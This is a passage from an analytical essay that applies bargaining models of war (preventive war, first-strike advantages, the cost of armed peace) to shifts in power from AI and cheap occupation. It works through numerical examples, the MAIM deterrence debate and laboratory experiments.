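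A government may also use AI to learn about its own strength. Gibilisco and colleagues point out that states hold exercises and test weapons partly for this reason, as Russia did with its Zapad exercises in 1999. In their model, B can spend resources to learn its own strength in secret before A makes an offer. If this takes too many resources, neither side knows more than the other, and they settle. If it takes very few, B always learns its strength and A takes that into account. The risk of war is highest between these extremes, when A cannot tell whether B has learned anything.

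If the possible odds span 0.4 and W = 0.3, B never learns its strength when doing so costs more than 0.05 of the prize, and there is no war. Just below that cost, the risk of war jumps to about 40 percent. As the cost falls further, the risk declines to 25 percent and stays there. Better simulations of war could therefore be most dangerous when they first become worth using. They would have to be private to have this effect, because if A and B saw the same results, neither would have an advantage to exploit.

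Some uncertainty may help keep the peace. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) describes a study by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, who argue that earlier work went wrong by looking only at the two sides in a dispute. Once they allowed for other countries that might join in, they found that greater uncertainty about a war's outcome was associated with fewer conflicts. This is compatible with the bargaining model if neither side knows what the other countries will do. The two sides can then bargain over the same average odds, and if they dislike gambles, the uncertainty widens the bargaining range. This reason for caution would disappear if both sides had a forecasting system that showed who would join, while if only A had one, A would gain private information that neither side had before.

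Better intelligence is therefore most likely to help if both sides have it and trust it. That is hard to arrange between enemies, who have reason to bluff and to keep their plans secret. AI can also help B deceive A's sensors. Even if both sides knew everything that matters about the present, they might still disagree about how far they could rely on a promise in the future.

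## How large a shift in power must be to cause war

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell looks for causes of war that operate even when both sides know everything about each other, and the main one he finds is a large, rapid shift in power. He uses Britain in 1939 to show the limits of private information as an explanation for war. By that summer, the British government had a fairly clear idea of what Hitler wanted. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." If uncertainty were the only obstacle to a settlement, a government that learned its opponent's true demands would concede them, because a settlement inside the bargaining range is better than a war. Britain instead became more willing to fight as its doubts disappeared.

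### Why concessions today are not enough

Suppose that A, the declining side, would win a war today with probability 0.7, but from next year on with probability 0.5. B is the rising side, and both sides know this. The discount factor δ is 0.95, and we assume for now that occupation costs nothing. The prize is worth 1, so a year's income from it is 1 − δ = 0.05. A war would cost each side half a year's income, so f = 0.025.

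If A attacks now, its war payoff is 0.7 − 0.025 = 0.675. B's is 0.275, so both would prefer permanently fixing A's share anywhere between 0.675 and 0.725 to war. B would promise A 0.7 now. But next year B's war payoff rises to 0.475, and B will no longer settle for 0.3. A can then keep at most 0.525 without a war.

B could offer A all of this year's income from the prize in advance, worth 0.05. Adding the most A can hope for later gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.525 = 0.549, well short of 0.675. Unless B can borrow against its future or find an outside guarantor, it has nothing more to offer, and A attacks. This is a preventive war, in which a declining side attacks now so that it won't have to bargain from weakness later.

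As with Germany in 1914, a declining state may go to war because it expects worse terms later, even if it does not expect to be attacked. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, it was never likely to invade the United States, even if Saddam Hussein had gone on to take Saudi Arabia. Fearon reads the war that followed as an effort to stop Iraq from gaining enough control over oil to dictate terms later.

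A could also solve the problem if it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms. B would then gain nothing from its new strength. But B knows that when next year comes, A will prefer the worse terms to a war.

### Two conditions for war

Fearon turned this reasoning into an inequality. Let r1 be the rising side's chance of winning now, r2 its chance from next year on, and c the declining side's cost of fighting, measured in years of income from the prize. The declining side attacks when:

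δ × r2 − r1 > c × (1 − δ)²

The left side is the growth in the rising side's chance of winning, with the later chance discounted slightly because it is a year away. The right side is the declining side's cost of war, multiplied twice by 1 − δ. The first multiplication converts the cost from years of income into a share of the prize's total value. The second is needed because keeping the peace saves A only the benefit of delaying the cost by a year. War would still be costly for A next year, so B will be able to demand more from A then.

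In the example, r1 = 0.3, r2 = 0.5 and c = 0.5. The left side is 0.175 and the right side is 0.00125, so the condition holds easily. A would attack even if the war cost it twelve years of income, because otherwise B could demand the whole prize from next year on.

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, proved a more general condition. It applies when two sides divide an income that arrives year after year, cannot bind themselves to future divisions, and can each lock in a share by force at some cost. War must come at some point if:

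A's war payoff now + δ × B's war payoff next year > the total value of the prize

A must get at least the first amount to avoid a war now, and B must get at least the second to avoid one next year. In the example, these add up to 1.126 (0.675 + 0.95 × 0.475), but the prize is worth only 1.

Subtracting both sides' present war payoffs gives the form that Powell used in 2006:

δ × B's war payoff next year − B's war payoff now > the total value − both war payoffs now

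The left side measures how much stronger B will become, and the right side, W, is the width of the bargaining range today. War is certain when the shift in a single period is larger than the bargaining range. In the example, the shift is 0.451 − 0.275 = 0.176, and W is 0.05.

The same condition explains some coups and civil wars. In a model by Fearon that Powell discusses, a government is briefly weak, and rebels could demand control of their region in exchange for peace. The government would like to agree, but once it recovers it will want to take the region back, so the rebels fight while it is still weak.

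The two conditions make different assumptions about who gains from later bargaining. In Fearon's model, the rising side unilaterally changes the division each year and the other side must accept it or fight, so the declining side gets no more than its war payoff. Powell's condition assumes that the declining side gets the most it could, which is everything this year and the whole surplus from keeping the peace afterwards. If the declining side would still rather fight, no way of bargaining can prevent the war. A war can therefore occur in Fearon's model even where Powell's condition does not hold.

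### Adding the cost of occupation

Occupation costs reduce what both sides can lock in by force. Let A's chance of winning fall from p1 to p2 for good, and let either side use up the same share k of the prize's value in holding it. A's war payoff now is p1(1 − k) − f, and B's next year is (1 − p2)(1 − k) − f. If A would keep the whole surplus in later bargaining, war is certain when:

p1(1 − k) − f > (1 − δ) + δ[1 − (1 − p2)(1 − k) + f]

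The first term on the right is this year's entire income. The expression in square brackets is what remains of the prize next year after B receives its war payoff. The table applies the condition to the example, with p1 = 0.7, p2 = 0.5, δ = 0.95 and f = 0.025.

| k | A's war payoff now | B's war payoff next year, times δ | Sum | Is war certain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.675 | 0.451 | 1.126 | yes |
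| 0.05 | 0.640 | 0.428 | 1.068 | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.605 | 0.404 | 1.009 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.535 | 0.356 | 0.891 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.214 | 0.539 | no |

A and B can get through the shift peacefully only above the threshold of about 0.11, and only if A keeps enough of the later surplus. Below the threshold they fight, even though each knows the other's strength exactly. Cheap occupation can therefore cause a war between fully informed sides when power is shifting, whereas it only narrows the bargaining range when power is stable.

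For very patient sides, with δ close to 1, the condition becomes much simpler:

p1 − p2 > p1·k + (1 − p2)k

The right side adds the occupation costs of two wars, one that A could threaten to start now and one that B could threaten to start later, each multiplied by the attacker's chance of winning. With p1 = 0.7 and p2 = 0.5, the sum is 1.2k, so war is certain when k is below 0.17.

The condition is equivalent to (p1 − p2)(1 − k) > k, which means that the shift in the sides' war payoffs must exceed k, the width of the range that occupation costs create. Cheaper occupation makes this more likely because it narrows the range and makes each point of military advantage worth more. If k is 0.5 or higher, no shift is large enough to make war certain by this test, even one that turns a sure winner into a sure loser.

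The simplified condition leaves out fighting costs because, at δ = 0.99, half a year's income is only half a percent of the prize's total value. Powell makes this point in a note on how to model the cost of war. Occupation costs recur, so their share of the prize's value does not shrink as the sides become more patient. The table keeps the fighting cost at half a year's income and varies only the sides' patience.

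| δ | f | War is certain if k is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.15 |
| close to 1 | close to 0 | 0.17 |

A more patient government also values this year's concession less relative to everything that follows. Patient governments are therefore more prone to preventive war in this model, and the recurring cost of occupation is their main restraint.

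### When the rising side sets the later terms

If B can set all the terms once it is stronger, A will get only its war payoff, p2(1 − k) − f, from next year on. A then attacks when:

(1 − k)(p1 − δ·p2) > (1 − δ)(1 + f)

With no occupation costs, this condition is Fearon's inequality in different symbols. In the example, the left side is 0.225(1 − k) and the right side is about 0.051. The threshold for k therefore rises from 0.11 to about 0.77, so A would attack even if holding the prize used up three quarters of its value.

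Expensive occupation does little to restrain A here. It makes victory today less attractive, but it also makes A less willing to fight next year, so B can then demand more. In the earlier case, expensive occupation weakened B's later threats, which benefited A.

Most negotiations probably fall between these extremes. The next table covers the case where A keeps a fixed share of the later surplus and everything else stays the same.

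| Share of the later surplus that A keeps | War is certain if k is below |
|---|---|
| none | 0.77 |
| a quarter | 0.35 |
| half | 0.21 |
| three quarters | 0.15 |
| all | 0.11 |

In the earlier estimates for a rich conqueror in a rich but rebellious territory, machines cut k from 0.6 to 0.2. If A would keep half of the later surplus, this puts k just below the threshold and makes war certain. If A would keep all of it, 0.2 is still above the threshold, so peace remains possible. If A would keep none, the shift in power is enough to make war certain even at 0.6, so the machines make no difference. Cheap occupation therefore matters most where the declining side would keep some bargaining power.

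Which case applies depends on what the rising side can do without the other's agreement. A state that can raise the price of oil or move its border posts is close to Fearon's rising side, but one that needs its neighbour's consent, ports or customers has to leave the neighbour a better deal. Trade could therefore reduce the risk of preventive war by giving a declining side something to bargain with after its military strength has gone.

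### How quickly power usually shifts

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, and Fearon quotes him with approval. Powell is more doubtful because he thinks differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to satisfy his condition, although he admits that realistic numbers are hard to find for such simple models.

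A rough calculation supports his doubt. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined military strength, so A starts with seven units and B with three. The table shows how many times stronger B must become within a year to make war certain, at the same δ and f.

| k | If A keeps the whole later surplus | If B sets all the later terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
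| 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | no growth is enough | 1.3 |

A country whose economy and army grow 5 percent a year faster than its rival's becomes 1.05 times as strong relative to that rival each year, which is too little to cause war in any row of the table. Powell notes that a declining side that sees the shift coming can also offset part of it by moving resources from civilian uses into its army.

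Alliances can change much faster than economies. An ally that brought B four more units of strength would immediately make B as strong as A, the same shift as in the example. Powell cites a study in which Fearon and David Laitin examined 30 randomly chosen civil wars in detail. Changes in foreign support for one side often coincided with the end of the war, and most of these changes seemed to have causes outside the fighting. This evidence makes sudden shifts in power more plausible, but it is about how wars end rather than how they begin.

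The best statistical evidence for the mechanism comes from American state politics. Parties that expect to lose a legislature are more likely to restrict what their successors can do, even though this makes policy less flexible. Legislative rules give control to the majority, so a change of a few seats can move all the power from one party to the other. Countries have no such rule between them, and Powell accepts that these findings are of limited use for explaining wars.

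The political scientist Colin Krainin extended the model to shifts that take many periods, and found that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war. Suppose that A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5 over five years, by 0.04 a year. The fall in any one year is too small to satisfy Powell's condition at δ = 0.95, even if occupation is free. But if A waits until the end of the decline, it would at best receive the whole income for five years, worth 0.23 of the prize, and the whole surplus after that. This is less than it could get by fighting now if k is below about 0.04, so peace cannot last the five years.

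If the sides are more patient (δ = 0.98), five years' income is worth only 0.10. If fighting still costs half a year's income, the threshold for k rises to about 0.12. A government that looks far ahead may therefore see a slow decline much as a less patient one would see a sudden decline. This makes Taylor's reading of European history more plausible than Powell's one-period condition suggests, but only where occupation would be cheap or the declining side would have little say later.

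### How fast AI could shift power

Economic growth is slow, but some researchers expect AI to advance much faster. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, debate what a race for AGI would do to relations between states. In it, Brundage forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable tasks that people perform on a computer, and that it will make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier to develop.

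Faster progress makes a lead more valuable even if the lead doesn't grow longer. Suppose one country is six months behind another. If both begin to progress twice as fast, the follower is still six months behind, but six months now brings as much progress as a year did before. If AI also speeds up the research that improves it, the leader may pull further ahead before the follower can use the same methods.

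Brundage's forecast is about work done on computers, though. Better software can quickly improve a cyberattack or the analysis of satellite images, but it makes an army stronger on the ground only after someone has built the machines and taught soldiers to use them. AI could therefore improve a great deal without a similarly large change in the chance of winning a war.

If AI doubled B's relative strength within a year, from three units against A's seven to six against seven, A's chance of winning would fall from 0.7 to 0.54. If A would keep the whole later surplus, war would be certain only with k below about 0.08. If B would set the terms, the threshold would be about 0.73. Even this shift, far larger than economic growth could produce in a year, would leave the outcome dependent on occupation costs and later bargaining.

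AI could also reduce occupation costs while it shifts power. The example uses the same k for both sides. If only B had the policing machines, A's costs of fighting now would not fall, but B's later demands would still grow. A would then have less to gain from conquering B and more reason to look for a way to stop the machines.

### Attacks on a rival's AI

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argue that a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would face sabotage or attack by rivals afraid of domination. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and want governments to use the threat as a deterrent. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's theory to the race for superintelligence and also finds a significant risk of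 war before one state builds it, mainly because of commitment problems.

The argument works only if the weaker side expects a very large loss. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the think tank IAPS of the arguments for and against each premise, gives the first premise as China expecting near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that either the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. In the model, this is close to p2 = 0. If A's chance of winning now is 0.5, war is certain when k is below about 0.28 if A would keep the later surplus, and below about 0.85 if it would not. The higher figure is more relevant, because a side that expects total disempowerment can hardly expect to keep the surplus. If Chinese leaders held this belief, expensive occupation would do little to restrain them.

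Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three scenarios in which a race for AGI might lead to preventive war, and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They found that a state was relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

Powell's condition does little to explain that difference. A monopolist whose chance of winning would fall from 0.9 to 0.6 when a rival caught up has almost the same motive to attack as a follower whose chance would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The difference may arise because a state that already has AGI knows what its rival is about to gain and may expect to lose little in an attack, while a state without AGI has to guess whether the danger is real and would be attacking a stronger opponent.

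An attack of this kind might not involve any conquest, since a state can destroy a data centre without occupying the town around it. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. It was already at war with the United States, so this was not a preventive attack, but data centres are clearly within reach of an ordinary air force.

Occupation costs still affect the decision because they affect what A would lose by waiting. If the two sides always settle in the middle of the bargaining range, a fall of 0.2 in A's chance of winning means that A loses 0.2 × (1 − k) of the prize from next year on. If a strike has an even chance of preventing the shift, A should be willing to accept a loss of up to 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.2 × (1 − k) to carry it out. That is about 0.048 when k = 0.5 and 0.095 when occupation is free, so free occupation doubles the loss A will accept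 to strike B's laboratories, even if A never intends to take any of B's land. B could offer compensation, but a whole year's income is worth only 0.05, and A already receives more than half of it.

For nuclear powers, the losses from a strike may be far higher than that. In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI will not end the great powers' vulnerability to one another's nuclear weapons. An attacker would have to destroy an entire arsenal at the first attempt, with no realistic way to test its plan, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off any network. Even a state with an overwhelming advantage in conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, AI cannot reduce a nuclear-armed state's p2 to 0, and that state's leaders have less to fear from waiting.

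Karl Mueller replies in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack because it expected that a rival's AI would neutralise its nuclear weapons, even if no AI could do so. According to the newsletter Import AI, Burdette and Demelash's study implies that telling policymakers how powerful AI could become may make a preventive attack more likely, yet withholding this information is hard to defend.

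The contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how strong a rival's AI is, so a fast and open race might be safer. Brundage thinks haste is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Openness would help with the private information problem that Kreps describes, but not with the commitment problem, which a faster race makes worse because power shifts more each year.

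Critics of MAIM would rather reduce the motive for an attack than rely on threatening one. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In 2026 the research organisation RAND set out a strategy called AGI Rideout, under which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without slowing its own progress. In the calculation above, better counters to a rival's forces make the shift smaller, so a state loses less by waiting. Resilient data centres make a strike less likely to work. If the chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the highest cost that A would bear for a strike falls from 0.095 to 0.038, even if occupation is free.

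## First strikes, territory that adds power, and the cost of staying armed

The shifts in power discussed so far come from outside the negotiations, through growth, new allies or new technology. But negotiating can also shift power, because a side that talks instead of attacking gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Where surprise helps, this weakens the side that talks. Powell therefore treats the danger of surprise attack as another case of a large, rapid shift in power.

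### Striking first

In the earlier example, A wins with probability 0.8, fighting costs each side 0.05, and only A would have occupation costs. Now suppose A's chance of winning is 0.875 if it attacks first and 0.725 if B does. The difference, 0.15, is the first-strike advantage. Neither side will accept less than it could get from a war it started. The table shows which divisions both sides would still accept.

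| k_A | W without the advantage | Lowest share A accepts | Highest share B concedes | Usable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.775 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.775 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.825 | 0.775 | empty |

As a rule of thumb, no division is safe once the first-strike advantage exceeds W. An advantage of 0.15 therefore leaves some safe divisions when W is 0.50, but none when W is 0.10. The rule slightly overstates the danger where occupation is expensive, because a better chance of winning is worth less to a side that must then pay for a garrison. In Powell's version, war destroys a share d of the prize whoever wins, and the usable range is empty when the advantage multiplied by 1 − d is greater than d. In the example, the usable range becomes empty once k_A falls below about 0.06.

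Fearon originally described this as the disappearance of the bargaining range. Powell objects that some deals are still better for both sides than war, even when the first-strike advantage is large. In the last row, a war that A starts is worth 0.825 to A and 0.075 to B, so both would prefer a deal that gives A 0.85 and B 0.15. But B could get 0.225 by attacking first, so A has no reason to expect B to keep to the deal, and A attacks.

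### Whether the threat of a long war deters surprise

Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue in *The Armed Peace* (2007) that a first-strike advantage is not enough to cause war. Surprise often decides a battle but seldom a whole war, as Japan found after Pearl Harbor, and Egypt and Syria found in 1973. An attacker therefore has to consider what happens if its first strike doesn't end the war. If the victim would fight on for long enough, with heavy enough losses on both sides, the attacker is better off not striking.

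The model treats war as a series of battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one. In the main example, each side starts with 30 units of resources, and they dispute a prize worth 12. Each battle uses up one unit of each side's resources and has an 18 percent chance of ending the war with one side's collapse. If both sides fight, either is equally likely to collapse, but in a surprise attack only the victim can. The winner takes everything the loser has left and spends nothing on occupation.

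At the start, an equal division of everything would give each side 36 units. A surprise attack right after the deal would be worth about 37.3, so the deal cannot hold. The sides fight twelve battles and then, if neither has collapsed, settle for 24 units each. By then there is less to win, and a surprise attack is worth only 23.97, so this deal can hold. Either side would have done better to hand over the whole prize at the start and keep its own 30 units.

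The first five battles would happen even if each side were certain the other would fight to the end. The sides could avoid the other seven if each could convince the other that it would fight to the end. They cannot, because both know they will want to settle after the twelfth battle, so an attacker risks only a limited war.

If holding the loser's resources used up half their value, the same steps would give a war of two battles instead of twelve. If each battle used up fewer resources, the war would be longer. In the original example, the sides settle only when they have enough resources left for at most 24 more battles. If each battle used up half as much, they would have to use up 48 of their 72 units before settling, instead of 24.

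Leventoğlu and Slantchev wanted to explain why so many wars end in a settlement. By their count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total military victory. Their example does not fit this record well, because the chance of getting through twelve battles without a collapse is only about 9 percent. Other values might fit better. With occupation costs of one half, about two thirds of the wars would end in a settlement.

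A side may also have faster ways to hurt its opponent than a long war. Leventoğlu and Slantchev give nuclear strikes as the extreme case and expect peace to be easier where such threats exist. First-strike advantages are therefore most dangerous between countries that cannot quickly do each other much harm, or where the first strike would destroy the other side's means of retaliation.

### Land that makes its owner stronger

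A concession can also shift power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Whoever holds such territory has a better chance in the next war, so giving it up invites further demands. This could give a threatened state a reason to fight at the first demand, before it becomes too weak to resist the next.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, shows that a state facing demands for territory that adds power usually does better to give way. In the model, A proposes a division of the territory each year, and B either accepts it or fights. The odds in a war depend on last year's division, because A needs time to make military use of new land. If B accepts, it keeps the use of its remaining land for another year but is weaker when the next demand comes. As long as a small piece of land changes the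 odds only slightly, A can always find a demand small enough for B to accept. A also prefers this to war, so there is no fighting, but B may lose its territory piece by piece.

If a side's chance of winning equals its share of the land, the size of each slice is:

slice = B's cost of war × (1 − δ)²

B's cost of war is measured here in years of income from the whole prize. With δ = 0.95 and a cost of half a year's income, A can take 0.00125 of the prize a year and would need 400 years to take half of it. With a cost of ten years' income, A can take 0.025 a year and would need 20 years. A low cost of war therefore protects B in this model, because B can credibly refuse all but the smallest demands.

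A's occupation costs affect whether A wants the slices, although they do not appear in the formula. If the people on the ceded land resist as they would after a conquest, A gains nothing from a slice that costs more to hold than it yields. Cheaper occupation could make such slices worth demanding, even if A can get them without fighting.

The process can stop before B disappears. If an extra 10 percent of the land adds only 5 percentage points to a side's chance of winning, and war costs half a year's income, A's share settles at 0.55 from almost any starting point. Fearon calls this case defence dominance. If 10 percent of the land adds more than 10 points, offence is dominant, and the side that starts with more land ends up with nearly everything. This happens even if the smaller side proposes the divisions, since it has to keep offering concessions to avoid an attack.

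Gradual concessions stop working when a small piece of land greatly changes the odds of winning a war. Suppose the next piece B concedes to A would have to include a mountain ridge that raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6. B would lose the ridge and bargain from a weaker position every year afterwards, so it may prefer to fight while the odds are still even. The same can happen if territory changes hands only in large blocks, because patient states may refuse to give up even the smallest block.

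In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can lead to war if the sides are patient enough. Powell points out that this depends partly on treating the loss from war as one-off, which patient sides hardly notice. If war instead destroys a lasting share d of the prize, a small jump can still cause war when the dissatisfied side sets the terms. When the satisfied side sets them, war is certain only if the jump is at least d ÷ (1 − d).

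In Powell's version, the sides' war payoffs add up to 1 − d, so d equals W. At W = 0.5, the probability of victory would have to jump by 1, from certain defeat to certain victory. The required jump is 0.43 at W = 0.3 and 0.11 at W = 0.1. Powell considered jumps of the required size rather implausible. That is reasonable when conquest is costly, but if occupation costs little, gaining a single mountain pass might produce a large enough jump.

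### Compute, energy and minerals

A seized mine or data centre would act like the mountain ridge if it added a lot to military power soon after it changed hands. Minerals fit this description badly because mining ore, refining it and building it into weapons takes years. The two sides can also divide the output by the tonne, and a small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, so gradual bargaining should work. Oil fields and power stations are similar, although a junction that controls a region's electricity may be closer to the ridge.

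Computing capacity could shift power faster, since its new owner can use it to plan operations or run weapons as soon as it works. But computing time is easy to divide. B can rent A a tenth of a data centre's capacity without giving up the building, and can cut off access if A demands more.

A factory that makes advanced chips is probably the nearest equivalent to strategic territory. There are few of them, half of one may be useless, and whoever controls the output can decide which armies get new chips. An invader might capture only the building, because the defenders could wreck the equipment first. If B gave up the factory in a treaty, A would expect it to work. B may therefore see the concession as more dangerous than a war in which it could destroy the factory, while A has more reason to prefer the treaty.

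Automation could have a larger effect on how much military strength a conqueror gains from captured wealth in general. If machines could run captured mines and factories without local workers and use the output to build more machines, each gain in territory would add more to the conqueror's strength. In Fearon's terms, a previously stable balance might become offence-dominant. A small lead could then grow until one side controlled almost everything, perhaps without a war.

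This would still take time. A two-sided model leaves out the countries that might join the weaker side, and it assumes that the conqueror turns new resources into weapons faster than the remaining defenders can improve theirs.

### The cost of an armed peace

The calculations so far leave out the cost of keeping peace, but a state usually needs an army to protect what it has. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government." In those circumstances, he thought, the United States might have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. It never started one, but Powell uses the letter to introduce a cause of war that requires neither private information nor a shift in power.

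Suppose staying armed costs each side 0.06 of the prize. Peace then leaves 0.88 for the two sides to share. A war that eliminates one of them leaves 1 − W if the winner can stop paying for an army.

| k_A | W if peace is free | Left after war | Left in an armed peace | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.88 | empty |

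When occupation is free, A expects 0.75 from war and B expects 0.15. These add up to 0.90, so no division of 0.88 can give both sides what they expect from war. The earlier conclusion that cheap occupation alone cannot eliminate the bargaining range therefore holds only if peace costs little.

In this example, the bargaining range disappears only if occupation is almost free, with k_A below 0.025. The threshold is higher for patient governments, which give little weight to the one-off cost of fighting. As that weight approaches zero, the threshold rises towards 0.15, where the expected cost of the garrison, 0.8 × k_A, equals the 0.12 that the two sides spend on arms.

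Powell's full condition also allows for a side that builds up its forces before attacking. Suppose that A's chance of winning is 0.05 higher if A does this and 0.05 lower if B does. War then becomes unavoidable at:

W < 0.12 + 0.1 × (1 − W)

The threshold for W rises from 0.12 to 0.20. An offensive advantage too small to eliminate the bargaining range by itself can therefore eliminate it when combined with the cost of arms.

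Coe calls this kind of situation a costly peace and argues that researchers have neglected it as an explanation of actual wars. The cost can come from armies or from sanctions that outside powers impose and will lift only if one side wins. Coe uses such sanctions to explain the civil conflicts in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. In either case, the cost of peace is enough by itself to cause war only if it exceeds the cost of war.

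Coe's main example of arming costs is the American containment of Iraq between 1991 and 2003. The United States kept forces nearby, patrolled no-fly zones and enforced sanctions and weapons inspections. In Coe's model, these measures slow Iraq's pursuit of nuclear weapons but cost both countries something every year. They also weaken Iraq, which makes the war they are meant to avoid quicker and cheaper. The model predicts war once containment seems likely to cost more than fighting.

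Both sides can expect to gain from such a war, which would be impossible if peace cost nothing. Coe argues that when peace costs more than war, outsiders who stop the fighting by making it more costly may leave both sides worse off. In the example, though, the possible gain is only 0.02 of the prize, and that figure leaves out any harm to the loser's people. If defeat cost B another 0.2, war would leave 0.74 of the prize and peace would again be better.

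The two sides would do better still if they could both disarm and share the whole prize. They stay armed because each fears that the other would exploit its weakness, so the war still results from a commitment problem. A reliable agreement to limit arms would restore the bargaining range.

As Coe notes, Fearon has also used the cost of arming to explain why democracies seldom fight each other. A government that would gain little from conquering its neighbour is easy to deter, so two such governments can live in peace with small armies. Cheap occupation would tend to undo this. If conquest becomes more profitable, deterring it takes more arms, so the cost of peace may rise while the cost of war falls. The table above keeps arming costs fixed, so it may understate the danger.

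### Whether the winner can disarm

The argument works only if victory saves the winner the cost of an army, but winners often have other enemies to arm against. In Coe's account, any cost of peace that continues after a war counts as part of the cost of the war. In the example with free occupation, war leaves 0.90 only if the winner stops arming entirely. If the winner still has to spend 0.02, a third of its former budget, war leaves 0.88 and has no advantage over peace. If it has to keep its whole army, war leaves 0.84.

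The objection that the winner would still need arms is weaker if the government is very patient, because war leaves nearly 1 when occupation is free. Even if the winner keeps its whole army, the loser's army is gone and 0.94 remains, compared with 0.88 under peace. The winner would have to double its military spending for peace to be as good as war.

Doubling is possible because a conquest may alarm countries that were not involved, as Soviet control of Eastern Europe did. A conqueror that could hold territory cheaply would probably seem more threatening than one whose army was tied down by resistance, since it could soon attack someone else. The saving is therefore most plausible where two neighbours are each other's only serious enemies, and much less plausible for a great power with several rivals.

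The cost of the conqueror's garrison is already part of k, so counting it again would be wrong. But an occupier that has stopped paying to deter an enemy may have to pay to police one instead. The United States no longer had to contain Saddam Hussein after April 2003, yet it kept troops in Iraq until 2011.

Robots could reduce this problem if the same machines could police a province and defend its border. The winner could then keep a smaller regular army, but its neighbours could not easily tell whether the robots were meant for policing or invasion, and might arm themselves in response.

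Machines may also make it cheaper to stay armed. If the cost of deterrence in the example fell from 0.06 to 0.03 a side, peace would leave 0.94. A war with free occupation leaves 0.90, so the bargaining range would reappear with a width of 0.04. Cheap occupation removes the range only if defence remains expensive, so a government that wants to avoid this kind of war has good reason to look for cheap ways to defend itself.

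## Experiments and the Iraq War as tests of the shifting-power argument

According to the shifting-power argument, a declining side fights now if it expects to do badly enough in later bargaining. History is a poor test of this because nobody can measure how much past leaders valued the future. Researchers have instead had students bargain for small sums under rules that fix the odds, the costs and the chance of meeting again. The results mostly match the models' predictions about the direction of each effect, but not its size. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a more direct test of the role of occupation costs, because the US government badly misjudged them.

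### Why a longer future can lead to fighting

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, had students play a game based on Fearon's model of preventive war. The rising player offers the declining player a share of a prize worth one point. If the declining player rejects the offer, they fight. Each loses 0.2 of a point, and the winner gets the whole prize for the rest of the game. The declining player's probability of winning a fight is 0.7 in the first period and 0.3 after that. At the end of each period, a computer decides at random whether the game continues. The chance of another period was 0.7 for half of the students and 0.3 for the rest. This chance serves as the discount factor, since players have less reason to care about periods that may never come.

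Fearon's inequality gives opposite predictions for the two groups. With a continuation chance of 0.7, the growth in the rising player's power is 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.19, far above the cost term of 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018. The declining player should therefore reject any first offer. With a continuation chance of 0.3, the growth term is negative, and the declining player should accept an offer of 0.73 or more.

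Each group had 36 students, who played every other student in their session once and then repeated all the pairings. In the first run, the two groups rejected first offers about equally often. In the second run, students with the longer future rejected 63 percent and the others 51 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. Among offers of at least 0.7, the rates were 61 and 35 percent, which is much stronger evidence of a difference. The students seem to have needed practice before they saw the problem.

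The model predicts the level of fighting poorly, since it implies rejection rates of 100 percent and zero. This is partly because players with the short future offered only 0.63 on average, less than they needed to offer under the model. Students in both groups also rejected nearly all offers below half, which suggests that many of them cared about fairness.

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested the related argument about the cost of staying armed, in which neither side is declining. Their 72 students competed in pairs for 100 points a round. Each paid 30 points for arms and chose either to split the prize or to fight for it. If either chose to fight, the fight destroyed 30 points in the first round, and a random draw with even odds decided the winner. The winner received the full 100 points in every later round without paying for arms.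 The table shows the expected earnings per player and what the students did.

| Chance of another round | Points if both split | Points if they fight | Students who chose to fight | Pairs that fought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 92% |

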